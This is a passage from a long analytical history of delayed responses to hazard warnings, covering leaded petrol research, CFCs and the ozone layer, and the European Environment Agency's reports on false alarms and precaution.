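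The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol under proper regulations. It acknowledged that it had examined few men, with a median exposure of about two years, and that widespread use might create very different conditions. It also warned that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body caused "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". The members insisted that the investigation continue and urged Cumming to ask Congress to fund it.

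### Why the study could not have found the harm to children

All 252 subjects were grown men, so the inquiry had no data on harm to children, just as the DES trial had none on harm to the daughters. The doctors looked for the known signs of lead poisoning, such as weak forearms, but did not test memory, attention or intelligence. Edsall had warned the conference that many more people suffer vague ill health from lead than develop recognisable poisoning, and that doctors easily overlook the vaguer cases.

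The two groups of drivers also worked in the same city, so any lead in the street air reached both. Comparing them could therefore show the effect of a man's own car but not the effect of everybody else's, which is the effect that would matter to a child living beside a main road. Very little of the traffic used leaded petrol yet. The 300 million gallons sold over 27 months come to about 133 million a year, less than 1% of the 15 billion gallons that Aub took as the country's annual consumption.

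Nobody knew how much lead the air would eventually contain. Reid Hunt, a Harvard pharmacologist on the committee, made a tentative estimate of 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre. According to Kovarik, he relied on a test in Ethyl's laboratory in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Henderson had told the conference that a man on a busy street might inhale half a milligram in ten hours, which works out at 100 to 125 micrograms per cubic metre. Philadelphia's air in 1977 contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms per cubic metre. Compared with that, Hunt's figure was at least 65 times too low and Henderson's at least 60 times too high, although Henderson was describing a busy street, where the air is dirtier than in a city as a whole. Regular measurements as traffic grew would have shown how much lead the air actually contained.

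### Forty years of company research

The Public Health Service never carried out the follow-up. Henderson had pointed out that its head, the Surgeon General, could neither forbid a fuel nor spend public money investigating it without a special act of Congress. In 1926 the service recommended limiting the additive to 3 cubic centimetres per gallon. Ethyl agreed, which removed the pressure for formal rules.

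Needleman and Gee report that Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded all the studies of tetraethyl lead for the next 40 years. Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, also directed a laboratory in Cincinnati that began with $130,000 from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. He argued that people absorb lead naturally, that the body can cope with it, that it is harmless below a threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. He put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, based on experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed lead for months or years. The threshold for children was 60.

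Kehoe's main evidence was that he found lead in everyone he tested, including farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City. His critics in 1925 had blamed faulty technique or hidden exposure for the lead in his supposedly unexposed subjects. Kehoe was probably closer to the truth on this point, because the committee also found small amounts in ten government laboratory workers with no known exposure. But comparing people could not show that these amounts were harmless, because Kehoe had no group without lead.

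Governments relied on Kehoe because hardly anybody else had data. A British committee took advice from Kehoe and Cumming, and concluded in 1930 that leaded petrol posed no risk even to police officers directing traffic. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop calling its fuel dangerous. In 1943 the doctor Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had suffered lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered Byers research funds and threatened to sue when he refused, and the work did not continue.

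### Patterson and the meaning of "normal"

The challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, clothing and his own hair kept contaminating the samples. He developed much cleaner methods and realised that the contamination was itself a discovery. He and his colleagues later measured lead in Greenland ice, whose layers can be dated, and found far more in recent layers than in those from before the industrial revolution.

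In 1965 Patterson argued that scientists had mistaken typical levels of lead for natural ones. Needleman and Gee put the amount of lead in modern bodies at about 600 times the pre-industrial level. If Patterson was right, Kehoe's Mexican farmers were contaminated too. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. At Senate hearings in 1966 he maintained that there was no evidence of danger to the public. Patterson lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

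His measurements proved that exposure to lead was enormous and man-made. He was also convinced that it made people ill, but the measurements did not prove this.

### Needleman's study of milk teeth

To connect exposure with harm, researchers needed to know how much lead a child had absorbed over several years. A blood test mostly reflects recent exposure, so testing a schoolchild may reveal little about exposure in infancy. Teeth retain lead for longer. Herbert Needleman, who later co-wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter, and his colleagues collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, measured the lead in them, and compared it with the children's intelligence and school performance. They allowed for factors such as family income and social status. In 1979 they reported that children with more lead did worse, with an average loss of about five IQ points.

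A loss of five IQ points, which industry representatives called insignificant, matters for a population even if it might not for one child. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the average falls to 95, no doctor could tell which children had lost the points, but the share of children below 70 rises from 2.3% to 4.8%, an extra 25,000 in every million. The share above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1.0%.

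Critics' one good objection was that poor families often live near busy roads, and their children may do badly at school for many other reasons, some of which researchers have not measured. In 1980 a British government committee could not reach a clear conclusion about small amounts of lead. As late as 1988, advisers to Britain's Medical Research Council thought the evidence was consistent with a small effect but not enough to prove harm.

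Other critics attacked Needleman's honesty. In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, but advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually dismissed the charge. A second inquiry in 1991, which Kovarik traces to a law firm representing Ethyl, also cleared him.

The case against lead no longer depends on his study. In 2005 a combined analysis of seven groups of children associated a rise in blood lead from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre with a loss of six IQ points. Ten micrograms per decilitre is a sixth of the level doctors once used to diagnose lead poisoning in children.

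### The phase-out

The United States began removing lead from petrol before Needleman published, partly for a reason unrelated to lead's toxicity. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust gases. Carmakers turned to catalytic converters, but lead ruins them by coating the platinum inside. In 1973 the EPA issued separate limits on lead on health grounds because, as the Oxford Lead Symposium explains, it feared that somebody might invent a converter without platinum.

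Ethyl and DuPont sued the EPA. They won in 1974 but lost in 1976, when the full appeals court held that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and that the EPA did not have to prove actual harm before regulating. The ruling, half a century after the conference, rejected the burden of proof that Kehoe had wanted. American petrol contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead per gallon in 1973. The limit was 0.1 grams by January 1986, and leaded petrol was banned from sale for road vehicles on 1 January 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

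Between 1976 and 1980, lead use in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%. *Lead in petrol* (1990), an article in World Health Statistics Quarterly, also describes a close correlation between the two. In the late 1970s, 78% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and by the early 1990s only 4% did. Food companies were also giving up lead solder in cans, so the reduction of lead in petrol does not account for the whole improvement.

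### Missing methods or controlled research

Nobody could have carried out Needleman's study in 1926. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* notes that blood tests for lead did not yet exist. Patterson's clean techniques were decades away, and separating the effects of lead from those of poverty requires a large survey and sophisticated statistics.

But researchers could have learned a good deal without these methods. The committee itself wrote that existing methods should allow investigators to follow the wider use of the fuel closely. Researchers could have gone back to the same garages every few years, added women and children, and measured lead in the streets. From 1943, Byers's patients gave them a specific reason to study children's behaviour. Substantial federal money for research on lead in children arrived only after 1970, and Needleman produced his main result within nine years. The lack of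 these methods might account for twenty or thirty of the 53 years between the committee's report and his paper. Most of the rest seems to have resulted from leaving the research to the companies that sold the product.

The companies controlled research in several ways. Ethyl could approve the Bureau of Mines' drafts, and Kehoe's laboratory chose which questions to study. Critics also lost money, as when Henderson's contracts with the bureau and Standard Oil ended soon after he called for an unbiased investigation. Needleman and Gee plausibly see this as retaliation, but the timing alone does not prove it.

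Congress did not fund the follow-up, although Ethyl did not stop it from doing so. European governments had their own scientists but did not do the research either. The companies could dominate the evidence for so long because public bodies were not collecting any.

Regulators also did not strictly need Needleman's evidence to act. Germany limited lead in petrol in 1972, and the EPA did so a year later, both well before his paper. They had more evidence than Cumming had in 1926, but still no proof of harm at everyday levels. They could act because they no longer required that proof.

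### The three delays

- **From first use to first warning:** none. Clark wrote to the Public Health Service in October 1922, almost four months before the first sale.
- **From warning to expert assessment:** two years and seven months to the conference of May 1925, and three years and three months to the committee's report of January 1926.
- **From assessment to effective control:** about sixty years in the United States, to the strict limit of January 1986, and seventy to the ban on sales for road vehicles. Worldwide it took ninety-five years.

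## CFCs and the ozone layer, a warning that came before the damage was seen

Thomas Midgley, who had helped put lead into petrol, led the General Motors team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s. Refrigerators then ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could injure or kill people when they leaked. CFCs did not burn and were far less toxic, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners. In 1974 two chemists calculated that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer. Nobody had yet observed any damage, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to cut production.

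### How a stable gas destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, between about 11 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. If there is less ozone, more of this radiation reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts.

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in air far out over the Atlantic, using a very sensitive detector he had invented. He thought they would be useful for tracing winds and saw no conceivable hazard in them. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California at Irvine, investigated where the gases eventually went and published their answer in *Nature* on 28 June 1974.

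They began with the lower atmosphere, where they could find nothing that removed CFCs quickly. The gases hardly dissolve in rain or seawater and do not react with other gases there. The amount in the air also roughly matched everything that industry had ever produced. The gases must therefore drift slowly upwards until, at 20 to 40 kilometres, they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to break off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

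Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone through a cycle of two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. In the second, a free oxygen atom pulls that oxygen away from the chlorine, which can then react with another ozone molecule. The chain stops when chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrochloric acid, but chlorine reacts with ozone about 1,000 to 10,000 times as often as with methane. The acid holds the chlorine only temporarily, because another reaction can release it.

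Molina and Rowland then worked out how much CFC would accumulate. If a gas stays in the air for τ years on average, 1/τ of it disappears each year. With steady production of *P* a year, the total stops growing when losses equal production, at

*M* = *P* × τ.

Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for an average of 40 to 150 years. At the time, the atmosphere held about five years' worth of production, so at constant production the amount would rise to between 8 and 30 times the existing level (they gave 10 to 30). But American output of fluorocarbons had grown by 8.7% a year during the 1960s, doubling about every eight years.

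To judge how serious this was, they compared it with a danger scientists were already studying, the nitrogen oxides that aircraft would emit in the stratosphere. Nitrogen oxides also destroy ozone, and researchers had estimated that a certain quantity would reduce total ozone by 6%. CFC production at the 1972 rate would eventually release chlorine atoms in a similar quantity, and the slower step of the chlorine chain ran six times as fast as the corresponding step for nitrogen.

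The paper also gave a strong reason not to wait for visible damage. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere, so any ozone loss would keep getting worse for some time after people stopped releasing them, and recovery would take decades or longer. As with asbestos, by the time anyone could observe the harm, people would already have caused much more of it.

### The aerosol ban of 1978

Other scientists took up the problem quickly. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had independently identified chlorine as a threat to ozone, also in 1974. Researchers had cited Molina and Rowland's paper 510 times by December 1987, according to *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), whereas Lucy Deane's reports on asbestos had circulated for years without anyone testing her claims. Balloon measurements soon showed that CFCs became scarcer with height in the stratosphere, much as the theory predicted. When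 regulators acted, nobody had observed a loss of ozone, but researchers had already confirmed parts of the mechanism.

In September 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, broadly endorsed the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. Its committee thought some regulation would almost certainly be necessary but recommended waiting up to two years for better measurements. Federal agencies began drafting rules almost immediately, and in 1978 they banned CFC propellants in most spray cans.

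The US government could act on incomplete evidence because the ban cost little, so by the *p* > *C*/*H* rule even a modest probability of harm justified it. Spray cans used a large share of American CFCs, but other propellants already existed, and products such as deodorant could be sold as sticks. Many consumers had stopped buying CFC sprays before the ban. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change, and the government did not restrict their use of CFCs.

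DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Robert Kehoe had made nearly the same promise about leaded petrol fifty years earlier. Both promises put the burden of proof on those who suspected harm. But this time public agencies and universities did much of the research, so the company could not control what evidence was produced.

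Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted aerosols, but most other countries did much less. World production of CFCs dipped and then began to rise again as manufacturers used more of them in foams, cooling equipment and solvents.

### Why the predicted losses shrank

The National Academy repeatedly revised its forecast of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued. Its estimate rose in 1979, then fell in 1982 and again in 1984, to a small fraction of the 1979 figure. These changes came largely from new laboratory measurements of how fast the chemical reactions in the atmosphere ran. Dozens of reactions affected the result, and correcting the rate of one important reaction could change the forecast substantially.

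The lower estimates weakened the case for further controls. If expected harm falls to a quarter of its previous value, *C*/*H* becomes four times as large, and a precaution that was worth taking at a 10% probability is now worth taking only at 40% or more. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s. Governments kept negotiating, but the Vienna Convention they adopted in March 1985 committed them mainly to research and cooperation and did not limit CFCs.

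Each revision improved how the models represented reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland had admitted in 1974 that they had considered only these reactions, and that scientists knew essentially nothing about what chlorine might do on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere. Ten years later the standard models still left out reactions on these surfaces. The models agreed that ozone loss would be small, but this agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because they could all be wrong for the same reason.

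### The hole above Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the 1950s. In May 1985 three of its scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported in *Nature* that ozone overhead in October, during the Antarctic spring, had fallen from around 300 Dobson units to around 200. (One hundred Dobson units would form a layer one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure and 0 °C.) The scientists suspected that chlorine was the cause, although their explanation still relied on reactions between gases.

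The missing process takes place on clouds. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over Antarctica, and it becomes cold enough for thin clouds of ice and acid to form in the stratosphere. Most of the chlorine there is in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which react with each other very slowly as gases. On cloud particles they react quickly:

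HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas builds up in the dark. When the Sun returns in spring, its light splits the molecules into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone within weeks. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this kind of cloud chemistry in 1986. It also explains why the loss was so much larger than forecast. The National Academy had estimated an eventual global average, but the hole was a deep seasonal loss in one region.

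An expectation about plausible ozone values, built into the software for NASA's satellite, slowed scientists down in recognising the hole. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as possible errors because nobody had seen values that low. It kept those readings, although a popular story says it discarded them for years. NASA scientists noticed the flagged readings in 1984, but were delayed when they checked them against a ground station at the South Pole, whose faulty measurements showed normal ozone. They submitted their findings to a conference before the British paper appeared, but did not present them until August 1985.

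### Why governments could agree in Montreal

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, little more than two years after the British report and before researchers had shown that CFCs caused the hole. The most convincing evidence came from flights into the hole from Chile that August and September, when scientists found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. They announced their results only after the signing. The hole put pressure on the negotiators, but they formally relied on the older forecasts of gradual global ozone loss.

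Agreement on CFCs was easier to reach than it would have been for asbestos or lead, partly because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's supply. Governments could control production at a few factories instead of policing millions of users. DuPont announced in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies were already subject to an aerosol ban and preferred international rules to further restrictions that applied only in the United States. Scientists could also measure the gases and the ozone in the atmosphere, so they would eventually detect large-scale cheating.

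The first version of the treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which would not have stopped chlorine from accumulating. But it let the parties tighten limits on substances already covered without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had longer, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, the parties agreed in November 2026 to provide the fund with $695 million for 2027 to 2029.

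### Experts on a timetable

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years, using expert assessments. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) counts the 2022 scientific assessment as the tenth and describes these reports as direct input to the treaty process. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) explains that hundreds of scientists contribute to each one.

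Work on the 2026 assessment began with a discussion paper in 2024. NOAA's published timetable set a deadline of 31 January 2026 for the second drafts, followed by outside review in April, a meeting in Geneva in July to settle the executive summary, and delivery of the full report by 31 December. The executive summary has now appeared.

Under the Montreal Protocol's timetable, experts review the evidence again even if nobody has raised a concern. By contrast, Britain's first BSE committee met only because the Chief Medical Officer insisted on it, and in 1926 the American committee on leaded petrol asked for further studies that the government never carried out. Because the Protocol's reviews are scheduled, experts re-examine even a reassuring conclusion at the next assessment, which matters in a field where the forecasts of 1979 and 1984 differed so much.

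One of the treaty's exemptions shows why later reviews are necessary. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks (raw materials) for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that they now put the figure at about 3.6%, and that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, although earlier projections had it falling. Together, a leak rate 7.2 times the assumed one and use 2.63 times the 2000 level imply emissions about 19 times what a 0.5% leak would have produced in 2000.

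A regular review also can't make governments act, or supply measurements that nobody has taken. At their meeting in November 2026 the parties discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because the atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reported emissions can explain. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they asked the scientific panel for further analysis but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. A four-year review cycle suits gases that stay in the air for decades, but would be slow for a hazard that changed within months.

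### When the ozone layer will recover

According to the 2022 assessment, ozone is projected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue. The World Meteorological Organization, which co-sponsors the assessments, gives these dates in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

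Reports from late 2026 differ on when the Antarctic ozone hole will recover. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), citing NASA and NOAA findings, projects recovery by the 2070s. A year earlier, IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) cited the same agencies for a date in the late 2060s. Newsbomb's *Η τρύπα του όζοντος το 2026 και η πορεία προς το 2060* (2026), a Greek article on European satellite data, still gives the 2060s. A fair summary is that the hole will recover around 2066, possibly some years later.

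The size of a single year's hole is weak evidence about this date. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, mainly because the polar vortex was unusually strong. Chlorine levels are a better guide. IT-Online quotes a NOAA scientist as saying that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by roughly a third since about 2000, relative to levels before the hole.

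Feedstock emissions could slow the ozone layer's recovery. Reimann and colleagues estimate a delay of 7 years (range 6 to 11) at middle latitudes, to about 2073. Without the delay, recovery would come in about 2066, far later than the 2040 given in the 2022 assessment, so the two estimates are evidently based on different measures of recovery. The length of the delay is therefore more informative than the date.

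### How early, and how lucky

The response came much earlier than it did for asbestos or lead. Two chemists described the mechanism eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and a government restricted a profitable product while the harm was still a prediction. But ozone over Halley Bay was already falling by the late 1970s, so the warning came only shortly before the damage began, and the European Environment Agency is right to include the case among its late lessons.

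Luck helped at several points. Lovelock was not looking for a pollutant when he measured CFCs, and the dispute over high-flying aircraft had already produced estimates of ozone loss that Molina and Rowland could use. British scientists happened to have a long series of ozone measurements from Antarctica. Industry's choice of chlorine compounds was luckier still, because bromine destroys ozone about 50 times as efficiently, atom for atom. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole could have appeared in the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

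The aerosol ban depended less on luck. Officials had a plausible mechanism, partial confirmation, a harm that would take decades to reverse and a cheap measure available, so acting would have been reasonable even if the theory had later proved wrong. It is harder to judge how much the treaty depended on luck. Without the ozone hole, the low forecasts of ozone loss made in 1984 might have delayed strict limits for years, although the treaty's flexibility and regular reviews would have made it easier to catch up.

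### The three delays

- **From first use to first warning:** about forty-four years, from the start of commercial production around 1930 to the paper of June 1974. Scientists could hardly have given a specific warning much earlier, since nobody had measured CFCs in the open air before the 1970s.
- **From warning to expert assessment:** a little over two years, to the National Academy's report of September 1976.
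- **From assessment to effective control:** two years for most American spray cans, and about twenty for CFCs as a whole in industrial countries, which were to end production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The ozone layer itself will take decades longer, because the chlorine already in the air leaves it so slowly.

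## The European Environment Agency's reports and the problem of false alarms

All the harms described so far turned out to be real. Most of them appear in the European Environment Agency's two reports, which argue that governments should act on warnings sooner. The reports cannot establish that credible warnings are usually right, because the agency mostly chose hazards that had already done damage. Deciding whether governments should act on more warnings also requires knowing how often warnings prove wrong and what is lost by acting on them.

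### How the agency chose its cases

For its fourteen case studies of 2001, the European Environment Agency asked contributors when the first credible scientific warning came, how and when the authorities responded, what the action or inaction cost, and what future decision-makers could learn. The contributors found the question about costs the hardest, partly because most were technical experts, not economists. An editorial team then drew twelve lessons from the case studies, deliberately using almost no outside material.

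The 2013 report is about 750 pages long and has twenty further chapters on particular problems, from mercury poisoning in Japan to floods. According to the European Environment Agency, its editors took advice on topics from an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of health researchers co-founded by the asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff. The editors approached only authors who had already studied their subject extensively, and outside experts reviewed the case studies.

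This method produced well-informed histories, but some authors were judging disputes they had taken part in. Joseph Farman, who had reported the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs. Herbert Needleman co-wrote the one on lead, and the Swedish cancer researcher Lennart Hardell co-wrote one on mobile phones that relies heavily on his own group's studies. By 2013, later research had vindicated Farman and Needleman but not Hardell.

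The agency also preferred settled cases. It later explained that it left climate change out of the 2001 report because there seemed to be too much legitimate controversy about it, and a chapter might have distracted readers from the lessons of asbestos and CFCs. That was a sensible editorial choice, but a collection that keeps proven harms and leaves out disputed warnings will make warnings in general look more reliable than they are.

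### The twelve lessons and the three delays

Most of the agency's lessons fit one of the three delays better than the others, though the agency did not group them by delay and points out that many of them overlap.

| Delay | Lessons, with the agency's numbering |
|---|---|
| From first use to first warning | Respond to ignorance as well as to risk and uncertainty (1); monitor health and the environment over the long term (2); look for blind spots in scientific knowledge (3) |
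| From warning to expert assessment | Reduce obstacles between disciplines (4); allow for real-world conditions (5); examine the claimed benefits as well as the risks (6); use lay and local knowledge (8); take account of different groups' values (9); keep regulators independent of interested parties (10) |
| From assessment to effective control | Compare alternatives and favour adaptable technologies (7); reduce institutional obstacles to action (11); act on reasonable grounds for concern instead of analysing for ever (12) |

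Scientists could shorten the wait for a first warning by studying a wider range of hazards. In the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance*, Philippe Grandjean counted journal articles about seven chemicals from the 2001 report, including asbestos and benzene. Of the 14,816 articles published since 1899 that named one of them in the title, 40% appeared between 2000 and 2009, when the dangers were already well known. A US review in the 1980s had found that 78% of the most heavily produced industrial chemicals lacked even minimal data on toxicity. Some further work on known hazards is useful, but it is unlikely to produce a first warning about other hazards.

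Expert assessments can go wrong when they assume that people will use a product as its designers intended. American regulators who assessed the petrol additive MTBE underestimated how much would leak from storage tanks at petrol stations. People outside the laboratory may notice such problems first. In 1994 French beekeepers reported that many of their bees were not returning to the hive in summer, and suspected a new insecticide that farmers were using on sunflower seeds.

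Some of the lessons about control concern the choice of remedy. In the 1950s European power stations and factories built taller chimneys, which reduced the smoke that was making nearby residents ill. But the chimneys spread sulphur over greater distances, where it acidified lakes, and their apparent success may have delayed attention to this wider problem.

### Why past disasters cannot show how often warnings are right

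Suppose companies introduce 1,000 new products, of which 20 are seriously harmful. Somebody gives a credible warning about 18 of the harmful products, but also about 196 of the 980 harmless ones. A historian who studies the 20 harmful products will find that somebody had warned about 90% of them. But when an official receives one of the 214 warnings, the chance that it is correct is only 8% (18 out of 214).

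These numbers are invented, but any collection of disasters has the same limitation. It may show how often people were warned before a disaster, but not how often such warnings turn out to be right. To find that out, researchers would have to list all the credible warnings from a given period before knowing which were right, and then follow each one.

The case histories are still good evidence of how institutions treat warnings. The minute recording why the Agriculture Minister left sick cattle in the food supply would show how his ministry treated a warning even if BSE had turned out not to infect people. And an official who knew that only 8% of warnings were correct might still act on all of them if the precautions were cheap enough.

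Hindsight makes the histories harder to judge. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and to estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. One group read the account without an ending, while four other groups each read that a different outcome had occurred. Readers without an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, but those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory, which did not happen, rose from 21% to 38% among people who had read that the Gurkhas won.

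In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but the knowledge still raised their estimates. The European Environment Agency asked its authors to do the same thing when it told them to judge by the spirit of the times, and the BSE inquiry's terms of reference contained the same instruction. Such an instruction is better than none, but documents written before anyone knew the outcome are a better safeguard. A claim that officials recognised a danger in 1988 is more trustworthy if it rests on a memo from that year than on an interview from 1998.

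### The count of false alarms

The agency's editors looked for false alarms to include in the 2001 report and invited industry representatives to submit examples, but found none they considered suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and the "millennium bug" in computers as candidates for later study.

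The 2013 report tried to fill the gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in which Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases of alleged needless regulation and found that only four met their definition of a false positive. The definition comes from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). It requires that a regulator took measures against a suspected risk and that later evidence gives "high confidence", meaning 67% to 95%, that the risk did not exist.

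| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives have little in common. The sweetener saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning. Scientists now generally agree that it does not cause bladder cancer in people. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture encouraged extra planting of maize because it expected a fungal disease to return. The disease returned but did much less damage than in the previous year. American regulators were slow to allow irradiated food, although reviews found it safe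 to eat. The fourth case is the swine flu vaccination of 1976.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. Their count cannot support such a strong conclusion, because they sampled critics' complaints rather than warnings or regulations. Four out of 88 is the share of those complaints that met their definition of a false positive. Many of the complaints came from a handful of authors, and a longer search might have changed the proportions.

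Hansen and Tickner classed 64 cases as real, false or undecided. Half are undecided, so the share of false positives is uncertain even within this sample. It would be 6% (4 of 64) if every undecided risk proved real and 56% (36 of 64) if every one proved unfounded. The true share is presumably somewhere in between.

The criteria also require high confidence that a risk was absent before a case counts as a false positive, but only a hazard and some exposure to it before the case counts as a real risk. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria label many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner's listing of the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk supports his objection, since the US Food and Drug Administration classes it as generally safe. The criteria also never count a heavy restriction on a small but real risk as a false positive, although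 this is what many critics mean by over-regulation.

Hansen and Tickner also apply their rules unevenly. They decline to count nuclear power as a false positive because critics who discussed accidents had ignored radioactive waste and cost. But they count food irradiation as a false positive on the grounds that it is safe for consumers, while admitting that they could not rule out dangers to workers. They also list BSE and vCJD as undecided, although the agency that published their report had treated BSE as a proven harm twelve years earlier.

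Excluding alarms that led to no regulation matters most for anyone deciding how to respond to a warning. In 1998 a small study of 12 children suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies later found no association. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case does not count as a regulatory false positive. But fewer parents in Britain had their children vaccinated because the warning frightened them, and a warning that causes that kind of harm is a false alarm in the sense used here. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental campaigners, attacked the classification on the Cambridge Network's website, but wrongly said that the report treated the MMR question as undecided.

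Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their judgements are partly subjective, and they published the full list so that others could repeat the exercise. The objections do not undermine one of their findings, that more than a quarter of the 88 examples of false alarms offered by critics were well-established hazards, such as passive smoking, PCBs and damage to the ozone layer. A claim that an alarm was false therefore needs as much checking as the alarm itself.

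### Four warnings from 2013

The 2013 report also covered several hazards whose outcome was still unknown. These are a fairer test than asbestos or lead, because the agency published its concerns before most of the evidence was available.

**Neonicotinoid insecticides.** The French beekeepers of 1994 blamed imidacloprid, a neonicotinoid, for their bee losses. In 2018 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that most outdoor uses of imidacloprid and two related insecticides posed a risk to bees, and the EU banned those uses. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could not grant emergency exemptions for seeds treated with the banned chemicals. Britain allowed one of them on sugar beet for several years after leaving the EU, but refused permission in January 2025 because of the danger to pollinators. Mites, disease and poor habitat also kill bees, so the insecticides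 do not explain every loss, but later evidence has largely supported the beekeepers' warning.

**Bisphenol A**, an ingredient of plastics and can linings, imitates the hormone oestrogen. In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily intake it considers tolerable by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment thought the evidence did not justify such a low limit and proposed one 1,000 times higher. But even the German figure is a twentieth of the old limit, so both bodies now think the old limit was too lenient. In December 2024 the EU decided to ban bisphenol A from materials that touch food, and gave makers of most products until July 2026 to comply. European regulators have therefore accepted the warning in part, but they still disagree greatly about how much bisphenol A is safe.

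**Mobile phones.** In 2011 the World Health Organization's (WHO) cancer agency classed the radiation from phones as a possible cause of cancer, mainly because of an international study and Hardell's research. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 human studies for the WHO and found with moderate certainty that phone use probably does not increase the risk of brain tumours, even after ten years or more. Another review for the WHO, published in 2025, found strong evidence that this type of radiation causes two kinds of tumour in male rats. However, researchers had exposed the rats' whole bodies for most of their lives, and the history of saccharin is a reason for caution about applying results in rats to people. The warning about brain tumours looks wrong so far, although these studies provide less evidence about any cancer that takes thirty or forty years to appear.

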